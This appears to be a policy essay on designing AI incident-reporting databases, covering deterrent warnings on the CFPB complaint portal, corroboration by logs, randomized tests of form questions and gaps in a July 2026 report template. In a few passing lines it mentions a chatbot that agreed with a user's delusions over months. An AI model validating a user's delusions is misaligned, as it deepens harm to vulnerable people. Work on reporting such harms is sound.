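Consumer groups make a good case that warnings on the CFPB's complaint portal deter people from filing. Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) describes the notices the agency added to the portal on February 4. The notices concern credit reports, and Cooley thought they applied only to complaints about credit bureaus, but the consumer groups say they also appear to people complaining about a mortgage or a debt collector. The groups called the warnings intimidating. An official of the Consumer Federation of America added that state attorneys general use the complaints as an early warning, so deterring people also deprives investigators of information.

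Marking and sorting address much of this, because they keep every report. In the example, the 130 people without logs are included alongside the 32 whose logs matched. The company could dispute their accounts but could not keep them out of the database.

The answer is incomplete in two ways. Researchers and journalists may decide to use only corroborated cases, and the other 130 people's reports would then be published but ignored. The company also holds the logs, so it partly controls which reports can be corroborated. A database can reduce that control by accepting evidence other than logs, and by recording when a company failed to reply or deleted a log after receiving a request to keep it.

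Marking also doesn't help people who give up halfway through the form. A database could measure how many people a question or warning deters by showing it to a random half of visitors and comparing how many in each group finish. A question about lawsuits is probably worth keeping if it reduces completed reports by 1%, but not if it reduces them by 20%. This test would be cheap and would settle more than the exchange between the CFPB and its critics has.

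Leaving out the checks would not protect injured people either. The CFPB imposed its new barriers after a flood of complaints it could not sort, and everyone who complains now has to get past them. Accepting fewer kinds of incidents can also exclude people. McGregor suggests that governments begin by collecting AI *security* incidents, since companies would resist less. This is politically realistic, but a family whose son's delusions grew during months of conversation with a chatbot would be unable to report the harm.

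### The July 2026 template

Sidhu and colleagues included a template for incident reports in their July 2026 paper on incident governance. It is designed for reports sent to an outside body, which gives each initial report an ID so that follow-up and final reports can refer to it. Reporters enter their name, affiliation and role, the AI model and its version, who was harmed and how, and what they suspect contributed to the incident. They also mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown.

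| Step | Evidence or practice elsewhere | In the template? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about role and interest | FAERS's lawyer code made reanalysis possible | Role only |
| Mark litigation reports | FDA's comparison with and without them | No |
| Ask for logs, version and date | Researchers have used posted transcripts | Version and date; no place to upload logs |
| Link duplicates and batches | Deduplication tried on posts from X; batch numbers only proposed | Follow-up reports only |
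| Limit automated filing | In use at the CFPB; effect uncertain | No |
| Warn against false statements | In use at VAERS; effect uncertain | No |
| Match to logs or another source | Medical evidence confirmed the RotaShield cases; routine log matching only proposed | No |
| Time-limited company reply | GAO's review of SaferProducts.gov | No |
| Separate levels | AIID's wording; separate counts only proposed | Partly, through "known" and "estimated" |
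| Open correction | AIID's guide requires it; the rule on settlements only proposed | Partly, through final reports |
| Measure of use, controlled study | RotaShield and thimerosal; only proposed here for chatbots | No |

Several of these gaps are to be expected, since a form wouldn't normally contain a company's reply or a controlled study. The missing question about legal or financial interest is more serious. An honest law firm could tick "third party" and give its name as the affiliation, which would make its batch of reports identifiable. But a client who filed at the firm's request would tick "user" and be indistinguishable from other users.

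Parts of the template are also stricter than necessary. It marks the reporter's name and the model version with asterisks, which presumably means they are required, although three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports. Many people hurt by a chatbot would not know the model version, but that field has no "unknown" box, as the date fields do. The template also defines an incident's end as the date when the system returned to normal functioning, which makes little sense if the chatbot was working normally when it agreed with someone's delusions.

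Sidhu and colleagues call the template a starting point. The most useful additions would be small: a question about legal claims and payment, a place to attach a log, and an "unknown" box for the version. With these additions, a database could have flagged the law firm's 200 reports on the day they arrived.
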